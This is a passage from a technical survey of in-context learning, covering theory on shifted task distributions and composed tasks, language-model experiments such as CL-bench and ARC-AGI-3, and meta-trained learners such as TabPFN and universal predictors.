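where tᵢ is how much the test tasks vary along the i-th main direction of the training tasks, and κᵢ is a penalty for that direction. E₀ does not depend on which directions the test tasks favour. The penalty is small for directions in which the training tasks varied a lot and large for those in which they varied little.

Suppose there are only two directions, with penalties of 0.1 and 0.8. If the test tasks vary only along the first, with a variance of 2, they add ½ × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 to the error. The same variance along the second adds 0.8.

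The researchers tested the alignment term on a two-layer nonlinear transformer, which the derivation does not cover. Across many test distributions, the term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's errors, compared with 0.39 for a common general-purpose measure of similarity.

The formula implies two exceptions to the usual advice to train on more tasks and on tasks like those in the test. First, if the test tasks vary mostly along directions in which the training tasks varied little, adding more training tasks can increase the error, because the layer fits its training distribution more closely. Second, the best training distribution is not always the test distribution. When training tasks are scarce, it can be better to concentrate them on the main directions more than the test tasks are, so that the layer learns a few directions well instead of many badly. This advantage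 shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

Developers can rarely know in advance which tasks users will bring, so they might prefer training data with a long tail of unusual tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, examine what this would gain and cost. For a Bayesian predictor that has seen T examples of a task θ, they bound the expected mismatch between the inferred task and the true one by

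(C/T) · log(1/π(θ)) + a term that shrinks like (log T)/T

where π(θ) is the prior density of the task and C is a constant. A rarer task has a smaller π(θ) and takes more examples to identify.

If the prior is a bell curve, log(1/π(θ)) grows with the square of the distance from the centre and reaches about 51 at ten standard deviations. A Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance has much heavier tails, so the value at that distance is only about 10. If the prior density is zero, the guarantee fails and the error may not disappear, however many examples the prompt contains.

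Heavy tails have a drawback in training, because a finite sample of tasks represents a heavy-tailed distribution less well than a light-tailed one. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression using priors with equal variance but different tails, then shifted the test tasks away from the centre. With unlimited training tasks, the Gaussian prior gave the best results for small shifts and heavier-tailed priors did best for large ones. With few training tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage even on distant tasks.

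The bound assumes that the network has become the ideal Bayesian predictor for its training distribution, and the wide-cap models had not done so. Where networks depart from that predictor, a prior of zero may matter less than the theory implies. But heavier tails only spread tasks more widely within a family, so a heavy-tailed distribution over linear functions still assigns zero probability to a cosine wave.

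Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a more general bound in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*. They show that the extra error from a shift in tasks is at most a constant times a distance between the training and test task distributions. This rules out a sudden collapse after a tiny shift only if that constant is small, and the constant depends on how sensitive the trained network's output is to changes in its context.

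A prompt can contain unfamiliar inputs even when the task is familiar. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the distribution of linear tasks the same and changed only the inputs. In their one-layer model, attention learns to match the query with identical inputs among the examples. If the new inputs are at right angles to all the training inputs, every match score is zero, so the model weights all the examples equally and does no better than guessing. Some failures on apparently new tasks may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs rather than an unfamiliar rule.

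### Building a new task out of familiar ones

Many tasks that are new as a whole consist of familiar steps. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026), Tong, Zeng and Zhang give a theory of when these steps let a model go beyond its training tasks. They start from the same obstacle as with the spherical cap: a Bayesian predictor cannot infer a complete task with zero prior probability, so it can answer only with a mixture of trained tasks.

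Their way round it is never to ask the model to identify the complete task. A plan divides the task into K steps, each of which is a trained task. At step k, the model receives an instruction for that step, N examples of the step and the result of the previous step. Its output becomes the input to the next step. The error of the final answer is then at most

Σₖ (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

The first term in the brackets is the risk of misidentifying step k, which shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. αₖ measures how well each example separates the intended step from its rivals. In an illustration from Tong and colleagues, the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris do little to separate "name the capital" from "name the largest city" because they fit both, whereas Australia–Sydney rules out "name the capital". βₖ covers difficulties that more examples don't change, such as a low prior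 for the step. εₖ is the amount by which the real model departs from the Bayesian one, and more examples need not reduce it.

The errors add up over the steps. If each of ten steps has an error of at most 0.01, the error for the whole task is at most 0.1, and one badly learned step can spoil the result. Tong and colleagues call this a standard argument about composition and apply it to in-context learning.

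The theory's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Someone has to supply the plan, since the theory does not cover how a model might find one. Every step must be a task from training, and the examples must identify that task for any intermediate result that could arise. The examples must also show the result after each step, which ordinary few-shot prompts do not. For the sum of a line and a wave, they would have to list the line's value and the wave's value separately before adding them. The models that failed on such sums were given only the totals.

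Tong and colleagues tested the role of familiar steps with Llama3.2-3B, a small language model that could already add numbers of up to five digits. They fine-tuned it on adding six-digit numbers, adding single digits, multiplying by ten and combining partial results, then gave it seven-digit sums. One plan for solving these sums used only those operations. For 4,821,357 + 3,164,208, for example, such a plan could add 482,135 and 316,420, multiply the result by ten, and combine it with 7 + 8 to get 7,985,565. The other plan's intermediate steps included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably.

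The model's confidence in the correct results stayed fairly steady from step to step with the first plan but fluctuated more with the second. With the second plan, the model also did worse than when it answered without a plan. Breaking up a task helps only if the pieces are easier for the model than the whole. The experiment is a modest test of the theory, because the researchers deliberately trained the model on the steps the successful plan required.

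Composition therefore lets a model do many more complete tasks than it saw in training, but only tasks whose steps it learned there. Twenty trained operations can form 3.2 million different five-step sequences, and the model may have seen almost none of them as whole tasks. It still can't do a task that needs an operation outside the twenty, unless some combination of the twenty can reproduce that operation.

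In this theory, a procedure outside the model joins the steps. A model that has to combine operations by itself must also have learned how to combine them. *BDH-CQ* (2026) reports on a recurrent model that had to infer operations on coloured patterns from examples. It solved all 72 tasks that combined rotating a pattern with moving it, 47 of 72 that combined reflecting with moving, and none of 72 that combined swapping colours with moving. In two of the three groups of patterns, the model could hardly swap colours, which would explain its failures there. In the third group, it solved all 24 tasks that required only a colour swap, but none that combined the swap with a move.

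Training a model directly on combined tasks may help it combine operations, but does not seem to teach it operations it lacks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes language models trained on combined tasks with reinforcement learning, which changes their weights. The models also improved on differently structured versions of the same problems, but improved only modestly on problems that required skills absent from the training, such as computing in several dimensions.

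## Do large language models learn new tasks from context or recognise familiar ones?

Researchers who train a small transformer on linear functions know exactly which tasks it has seen. Nobody knows this for a large language model, so its success after a few examples has two possible explanations. In task recognition, the examples only indicate which known task the model should perform. In task learning, the model uses the examples to work out a relationship between inputs and outputs that it did not learn in training.

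A prompt might contain three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by an unmarked fourth. A language model has been trained on enough reviews to judge their tone, so it needs the examples mainly to establish that the answer should be one of those two words. If the prompt instead marks a review "zorp" when its third sentence contains a number and "quil" when it doesn't, the model has to find the rule in the examples. Many prompts combine a familiar task with something new to learn. With the list of otters and cheeses, a model can already distinguish animals from foods but has to learn which label goes with each.

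In the regression experiments, the specialised predictor only recognises tasks, because it chooses among stored ones. The general predictor can learn new tasks, but only within a family it already has. In language models too, the difference between learning a task and recognising it is partly one of degree, and depends on how much of the task the model had already learned in training.

### Random labels and flipped labels

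Early evidence suggested that models recognise familiar tasks rather than learn new ones. Min and co-authors reported in 2022, as Niu and colleagues recount, that language models often classified texts correctly even when the examples in the prompt had randomly shuffled labels. The models could not have learned from such labels how texts and labels go together, so they must have learned it in training. The examples could still show what kind of text to expect, which labels to choose from and how to lay out the answer.

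A year later, Wei and co-authors published results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. Small models relied heavily on the label words' existing meanings, but large ones could work with labels whose meanings were unrelated to the task. Large models also followed flipped labels, answering "negative" for a positive review when the examples in the prompt were labelled that way.

Both results can hold, even for a single model. For example, a Bayesian predictor might allow for only two rules, the normal one and its reverse, and give the normal rule a prior a million times higher. If it assumes that 90% of labels follow whichever rule applies, each normal label multiplies the odds for the normal rule by 9, and each reversed label divides them by 9. Random labels largely cancel out. With 16 of them, the reversed labels outnumber the normal ones by enough to overturn the prior in only about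 4% of prompts. Flipped labels all count in the same direction, so seven are enough (9⁷ is about 4.8 million).

Model size may matter because small models get less information from each label. In the same calculation, if the predictor assumed that only 60% of labels follow the rule, each label would shift the odds by a factor of just 1.5, and it would take 35 flipped labels to change the answer. Niu and colleagues cite a similar explanation from other research, that larger models can process more features of the context.

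The random-label result therefore shows how strong a model's prior is on a familiar task, not that the model cannot learn from labels that follow a consistent rule. But neither experiment required the model to learn a wholly new task, because flipping or replacing the labels leaves it with a distinction it already makes. On Wang and colleagues' random linear rule, which matches no such distinction, Llama-3-8B did little better than chance.

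### Neither memorised text nor a symbolic rule

Niu and colleagues tested the Pythia models to decide between two extreme views of in-context learning. The first is that a model reproduces text it has memorised. Golchin and co-authors had supported this view by finding that, where examples in the prompt improved performance, performance correlated very strongly with memorisation. The second is that the model carries out a symbolic algorithm, a rule such as "copy whatever followed this item last time" that works the same way for every item.

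To rule out memorised answers, they built four of their six tasks from random tokens. In one, each example is a random sequence followed by the token at a fixed position in that sequence. After "40 ids node -> ids" and "Tim crane yes -> crane", the correct continuation of "total mark Yolk ->" is "mark". In another, the model has to learn that any sequence containing a certain token gets a certain label. A third repeats a pattern but inserts a different random gap each time, so the model can't match the two versions token by token.

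The models could follow such patterns, which counts against the first view. But they did worse when the patterns used rarer tokens, or when irregularities such as gaps obscured them. A symbolic rule for copying the second item would not depend on how common that item is. The differences between easier and harder versions of a task mostly persisted as training went on. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but is not an independent symbolic algorithm.

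There is strong evidence that the models were not recalling memorised answers, but weaker evidence that they learned a new kind of task, because lists of items joined by arrows and text that repeats part of a list are both common on the web. Models larger than Pythia might also depend less on token frequency.

### Facts that no document contains

Another way to exclude stored answers is to invent the facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, wrote datasets full of nonsense words and either put them in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them.

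One dataset contains 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". A second dataset contains pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. Without the data, the model performed near chance on both, so it did not know the answers beforehand. It did better with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

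The difference between in-context learning and fine-tuning was largest on a set of 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, taken from earlier research. For some of the celebrities, the sentences always gave the name before the description, while the test gave the description and asked for the name. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it scored nearly zero because it always preferred names that had followed descriptions in the training sentences.

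Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on a more complex dataset. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The model had to infer, for example, that gruds are rony from the statements that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Context again helped more than fine-tuning overall, but the improvement was minimal when the data gave only one fact about a category, which was the larger category it belonged to.

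These experiments show that a model can draw conclusions from facts that are new to it, but the forms of inference are not new. Reversing a comparison and chaining two statements are both common in ordinary text, and the nonsense categories kept the structure of real ones. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers taught the model an invented procedure for transforming expressions, which they called "derivatoids". Context again worked better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples, but the procedure resembles taking a derivative, which was surely covered in the model's training data.

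Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the dataset. It then often did better than putting the dataset in context. So the weights can hold the conclusions, but fine-tuning on the facts alone does not reliably produce them.

### Languages invented for the test

Formal languages let researchers invent the rules as well as the facts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, generated strings from probabilistic grammars, sets of rules that replace symbols step by step until only tokens remain. In one of their languages, the symbol A14 becomes either A11 A10 A12 or A10 A11 A12. A10 then becomes "3 1" or "1 2 3", A11 becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5", and A12 becomes "9 8 7" or "8 7", so A14 can produce "6 5 3 1 8 7". A full string combines several such blocks. The example string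 in the paper has a probability of 0.5²³, or about one in eight million, so new strings are easy to produce.

The researchers tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on six languages made from two grammars and three sets of tokens. Each model received between 1 and 1,024 strings, in its prompt or through fine-tuning, with no instructions. To measure what it had learned, they compared the probabilities it gave to new correct strings and to incorrect ones, some of which differed from a correct string by only a few tokens. A model that has learned the language should give the correct strings higher probabilities. Comparing strings within each model avoids comparing raw probabilities between models, which differ for many reasons unrelated to the language.

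Models usually learned the language better from fine-tuning than from context, although a few did nearly as well from context. When the test language differed from the one in the examples, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the languages were similar. Fine-tuned models of all sizes performed about equally well, but their ability to learn from context varied widely and improved with size.

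In-context learning was also sensitive to the choice of tokens, while fine-tuning was robust to it. Replacing one set of tokens with another leaves the grammar unchanged, so it should not affect a learner that extracts only the rules. Niu and colleagues found a similar dependence with different models and tasks, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of either experiment. These models seem to use expectations about particular tokens as well as a general method for finding patterns.

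The results appear to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who found that context did better than fine-tuning, but the two studies tested different abilities. Drawing a conclusion from two stated facts takes a few steps of reasoning, while telling correct strings from nearly correct ones takes precise statistics, which many rounds of gradient descent are good at collecting. The languages are also not entirely unfamiliar, since natural language has the same nested structure.

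### Learning from a long document

Users more often ask a model to apply a manual or a set of rules than to continue a pattern. Dou, Zhang and colleagues released CL-bench in February 2026 to test how well models do this. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which contain material that was meant to be absent from pretraining. Domain experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and altered some, for example by changing scientific definitions. They took other material from new or very specialised sources. Each context took about 20 hours to prepare.

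Tasks have 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average, and a response counts as correct only if it meets all of them. In one task, the context is the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and the user demands a launch using a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out a mandatory airspace request and didn't fill in the drone or its destination. The response failed because it met only two of the task's four requirements.

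The best of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models scored lowest, averaging 11.8%, on tasks that required them to infer a law from data or act in a simulated environment instead of applying a rule stated in the context. Those tasks also had the longest contexts, averaging 16,700 tokens against 10,400 for the whole benchmark. Longer inputs lowered scores throughout, so length may explain part of the gap.

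Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This shows that the tasks depend on their contexts, though it may be weaker evidence than it seems. A response has to meet every requirement, including details of format that only the context specifies, so a model that knew much of the subject would probably still fail without the context.

The strict scoring also understates how much the models learned. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved 22.6% of the tasks. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would meet all of them in only 17% of such tasks. Among responses that missed only one requirement, 75% missed a local rule about the form or procedure of the answer. For instance, a log of events might have to flag a missing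 event number with an exact phrase that the context gives far from its description of the events.

Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods, including ones that retrieve relevant passages or have the model check its answer. None improved the score by more than one percentage point. They then had GPT-5.1 list the context's rules, answer, check the answer against the list and correct it, which raised its score to 28.1%. Using a list from a different task lowered the score below the original, so the benefit came from the context's own rules and not from the extra work. When asked directly, the model could list rules covering 94% of the relevant requirements, so it had mostly understood them but failed to apply them.

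Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, achieved a similar gain by having copies of a model set each other questions about a context and write a short guide to the points they got wrong. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8% with the guide in its prompt. The weights stayed the same in both cases, so a model's first score on a context can understate what it can learn from it.

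Newer models have improved only modestly. *Learning to Learn from Context* reported in September 2026 that Hy4-preview solved 27.6% of tasks and Kimi-K3 solved 27.0%. It did not test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may score higher. A companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), has 405 tasks based on group chats, personal archives and similar records. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of them in April, and Hy4-preview later solved 21.5%.

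### Learning a game by playing it

In the tests so far, the context contains the examples or rules from the start. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) explains that neither the rules nor the goal is stated. A model has to try actions, observe what changes and work out both. The results of its actions accumulate in its context, and its weights stay fixed unless the system around it updates them.

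In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that humans could solve every environment at launch, while frontier models scored under 1%. Model scores then rose quickly, and the table shows the launch results alongside later ones.

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
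| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's own tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports Claude Fable 5.2's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes ARC Prize's finding that GPT-6 Astra did better than humans on 96% of the game levels. While playing, the model wrote compact notes on each game, including the lengths of mechanisms and what each control did. These notes are good evidence that it had learned something about the particular game, since the games differ in these details. Marcus calls the results impressive but points out that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he suspects it will be weaker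 on open-ended tasks in the real world.

### What explains the rise?

The harness is the software that passes the game's state to the model, carries out the model's actions and decides which earlier text stays in the context. It clearly has a large effect on the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's interface. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard run already used the maximum reasoning effort (EconoTimes, 2026), so a lack of time to reason does not explain the lower score.

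OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model improved when it kept its earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older parts of a long context. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

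The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is too strong a conclusion to draw from such differences. The adapted harness explains the step from 62.7% to 99.9%, but models have scored between 60% and 80% without it. Retaining a model's own reasoning lets it keep using what it has already found out, which it must do to learn from a long context, but doesn't give it the rules of a game. A low score with a harness that discards this reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model can't learn.

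Reasoning is harder to separate from in-context learning. When a model writes down a guess about a game, tests it and notes the result, it adds to its own context and can use those notes to choose later actions. Better reasoning therefore partly means producing more useful context to learn from. But more reasoning does not always help much. On CL-bench, raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 gained little or nothing on several kinds of task.

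Testing whether models have become better at learning itself requires comparing the same model with and without practice. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, using a relatively obscure card-based board game. A model plays the game's opening segment ten times and can keep notes between games. Its score, out of 21 objectives, is the better of its last two games. In a separate run, the model plays only two games, without practice. The difference between the two scores is its learning score, which excludes whatever skill it brought from training.

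In July 2026, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two to three. Epoch AI attributes the earlier failures to poor notes and has seen more capable models write better ones. This is fairly direct evidence that models have become better at learning from context, including at deciding what to write down.

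A high score alone would not have shown that. GPT-6 Astra's results rose sharply because it exploited one card that bypasses much of the game, a trick the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure learning of the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick.

Wider training is the hardest explanation for outsiders to test. ARC Prize keeps the games for its official scores out of general circulation, which prevents models from memorising them, but once a benchmark is public, developers can train models on similar games. The games in the test are then new tasks of a familiar kind. Relevant training can make a large difference. For example, training on questions about altered documents raised a smaller model's CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%. But no one outside the companies can say how many puzzle games the leading models have trained on, or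 how well they would do without that training.

Some high scores on these benchmarks also come from models whose weights are not fixed. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to test-time adaptation. That term often includes updating a model's weights on the task at hand, which would not be in-context learning.

All four explanations are probably partly right. The evidence is strongest for the effect of the set-up, because researchers changed it while keeping the model the same. The practice runs support the explanation that models learn better from context. Reasoning and wider training plausibly contributed too, but their effects have not been measured, and improved training may well have produced the better learning.

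### How can anyone tell that a task is new?

Checking whether a test's questions occur in the training data is difficult even when that data is public. The data can run to trillions of tokens, and a search for exact matches will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Niu and colleagues therefore count it as memorisation when a model has seen text with similar word statistics, even if it never saw the question itself. They cite a survey that found contamination of 1% to 45% in widely used benchmarks, and other research that found models do surprisingly well on datasets published before the models' training data was collected. The training data of most leading commercial models is secret, so outsiders cannot search it.

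Test designers can compare a model's answers with and without the context. *Learning to Learn from Context* uses this check to select training questions. A model answers each question twice, once with the document and once from memory, and the researchers keep the question only if the document makes a large difference. About a third of the generated questions failed, even though the researchers had already renamed the entities and changed the numbers in every document. In another check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it. When the researchers rewrote the standard, the model's score without the document fell almost to zero.

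That check shows that the facts are new to the model, but the method for using them may still be familiar. Each test in this section leaves something that the model could have learned in training:

| Test | What is new | What may be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of random tokens | The sequences | Copying, finding a position in a list |
| Nonsense facts | The names and the facts about them | Reversing a comparison, chaining statements |
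| Invented grammars | The strings and the exact rules | Nested structure |
| CL-bench | Facts, rules and procedures | Types of document and ways of reasoning about them |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and goal of each game | Puzzle games as a type |

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that CL-bench supplies new knowledge but relies on the model's existing ability to reason with it. A fictional country's laws still have offences, exceptions and precedents, so a model trained on real law has already learned what to look for. Whether applying the fictional laws counts as a new task depends on how broadly one defines the task family.

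The most convincing test would be to train two language models in the same way, except that one model's training data leaves out a whole family of tasks, and then compare how well each learns that family from its prompt. Researchers already use this test on small models. Chen and colleagues altered parallel phrases in training text, and Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for repetition, but neither group left out a family of tasks. Running the experiment on a large model would be very expensive, and someone would first have to find every passage in the training data that belongs to the family.

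## Can training produce a general-purpose in-context learner?

Ordinary text contains implicit tasks, but nobody chose them to teach a model how to learn. Researchers who generate the training tasks themselves can make them as varied as they like, and several groups have done so to find out how general an in-context learner can become.

### Thousands of scrambled image tasks

In an early attempt, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues turned MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into thousands of tasks (*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, 2022). For each task, they multiplied all the images by the same random matrix, which scrambles the pixels, and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer read a series of scrambled images and predicted each label before it appeared. On a new task, the transformer could get the labels right only by comparing each image with earlier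 labeled ones.

With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them and labelled their images correctly from the start of a sequence, so the examples added nothing. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, and its accuracy rose within a sequence, but only on those tasks. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough model, accuracy also rose on new scramblings and on images from other datasets. The thresholds in regression are of the same order, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence.

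Adding tasks beyond that did not always help. The loss could stay almost flat for about 35,000 training steps before the model began to learn from its context. This plateau grew longer with more tasks, and some runs ended before the loss fell. Using one fixed shuffle of the labels for part of every batch removed the plateau. The model memorised that shuffle first, then learned the general method.

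The table compares the accuracy of a transformer trained only on scrambled MNIST with that of an ordinary network fitted by gradient descent. Both classify an image after the same 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score 10%.

| Test images | Trained transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
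| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The transformer beat gradient descent on all five datasets, so its poor results on photographs don't show that training on digits limited it. Ninety-nine scrambled photographs may be too few for any method to learn from without prior knowledge of photographs. When Kirsch and colleagues first passed the images through a network trained on a large photo collection, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%, although the in-context learner had still trained only on MNIST. Its general method of learning had not made up for the lack of knowledge about photographs.

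The learner was also general only within one format, sorting fixed-size vectors into a fixed set of classes. The researchers list this as a limitation.

### Learning from synthetic tables

Predicting one column of a table from the others is a more practical problem. For example, a hospital might want to estimate a patient's risk from a spreadsheet of earlier patients. For about 20 years, the best tools for this were gradient-boosted decision trees, which need separate training for each table.

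TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network) uses in-context learning instead of fitting a new model to each table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a transformer that takes a whole table as its context, including the rows with missing answers, and predicts those answers in a single pass, using the same weights for every table.

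The transformer's training data contained no real tables. A program generated about 100 million synthetic ones, each in five steps:

1. Choose the size and difficulty of the table at random.
2. Draw a random causal graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop.
3. For each row, feed random noise into the starting nodes and pass it along the arrows. Each arrow applies a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise.
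4. Pick some nodes as the columns and another as the target to predict.
5. Make the table messier, for example by deleting values, because real tables have gaps too.

During training, the transformer received the target for some rows and predicted it for the rest. The generator serves as the prior. If training succeeds, the transformer's predictions approximate Bayesian predictions under that prior.

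Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0. On classification, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with default settings, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest tree-based method. Tuning raised TabPFN's average to 0.952 and CatBoost's to 0.822. CatBoost still scored higher on some datasets.

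The network had trained on no real tables, so it could not have memorised the answers, whereas memorisation is hard to rule out for language models. The result is some of the best evidence that a network can learn a useful procedure from invented tasks and apply it to real ones.

Later versions handle much larger tables. The limits below come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the company that develops the model.

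| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 (the *Nature* version) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Prior Labs still trained TabPFN-3 only on synthetic data, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). In September 2026, version 3.5 ranked first on TabArena, a standard benchmark. Every entry in the top ten was either a model of this kind or an automated system that combines many methods.

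It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from better priors because, as *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out, the second version changed the architecture and the prior together. Other groups have built different generators, such as one mentioned in *TabICLv2* (2026) that mixes causal graphs with collections of decision trees.

### Where real tables depart from the prior

*Seldon TFM family* (2026) states that a network trained this way works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from the generator. One common mismatch is that the usual generators draw the known rows and the new ones from the same process, while a hospital's model may have to predict for patients of another hospital, or for next year's patients.

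*Beyond IID* (2026) compared three tabular foundation models, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight older methods on 142 real datasets. Some tests held out random rows, while others held out whole groups (such as one country) or the most recent rows. The foundation models did best on small tables and random rows. They were competitive on the most recent rows in tables of up to 100,000 rows, but did worse than tree-based methods and conventionally trained neural networks on new groups and very large tables.

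These failures can be hard to notice because the network still returns a prediction for every row. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, therefore built a separate monitor that warns when new rows differ from the known ones in a way that harms accuracy. They also tested an earlier version of TabPFN whose generator let the causal process change over time. Adding this one kind of shift to the prior did not prepare the network for shifts in general. Across their 14 datasets, every shift that had been harmful remained harmful, and performance got measurably worse on three datasets. All three consist of images, which are far from the gradual changes that the generator was meant to imitate.

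Prior Labs responded to the weaknesses more directly in version 3.5 by adjusting the generator to produce tables whose test rows come from a different group, tables with many columns, and tables whose columns have many categories. The new model improved on every part of the benchmark behind *Beyond IID* and ranked first overall, but tuned neural networks kept their lead on new groups, later rows and large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, version 3.5 matched the best older methods for new groups and later rows, although Prior Labs departed slightly from the benchmark's evaluation procedure on some of the grouped datasets.

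The developers also doubled the width of the main transformer and changed how it reads each cell, so the new tables in the prior may explain only part of the improvement.

### Learning to predict the output of any program

A much wider prior would cover every pattern that a computer can produce. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives a program of ℓ bits the prior weight 2^(−ℓ). The probability that a sequence begins with x is then

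M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations count for more. If the shortest program for the true process has K bits, the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most K ln 2, even over an infinite sequence. For K = 100, that is about 69. Every computable rule has a prior above zero, so no family of computable rules would be entirely new to the learner, though some rules would take longer to learn.

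No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) asked how close a trained network could get. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran them, and trained transformers, LSTMs and other networks to predict the outputs. They proved that a network trained on such data approaches Solomonoff's predictor if the network can represent it, training finds it, and the amount of data and the limits on the programs grow without bound.

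In the experiments, each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and output 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted the outputs better. The transformers also transferred a little of what they had learned to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. The researchers also trained networks on a simpler family of random sources, for which they could compute the best possible predictions. The largest transformer and LSTM matched these predictions, so networks can learn to average over a large set of possible sources. But the transformers failed on sequences from these sources that were four times as long as those in training.

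Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal. They trained each network on 64 million sequences, which is a small amount of data for that purpose. Under Solomonoff's prior, a pattern with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ would have about a one in 17,000 chance of appearing at all in a sample of that size. A network that has never seen the pattern can predict it only by generalising from other patterns, and the theory does not guarantee that it will.

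### What a nearly perfect predictor can miss

How much can small imperfections cost? Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose total loss on a sequence is, on average, at most η bits above the ideal. On a task with prior weight w, they prove that its squared errors add up to at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term in the brackets reflects the ideal predictor's own error, and the second is the extra error from the imperfection. Suppose η is 0.01 bits. If one training sequence in a thousand comes from the task, both terms are about 10. If only one in a million does, the first term rises to about 20, but the second rises to 10,000.

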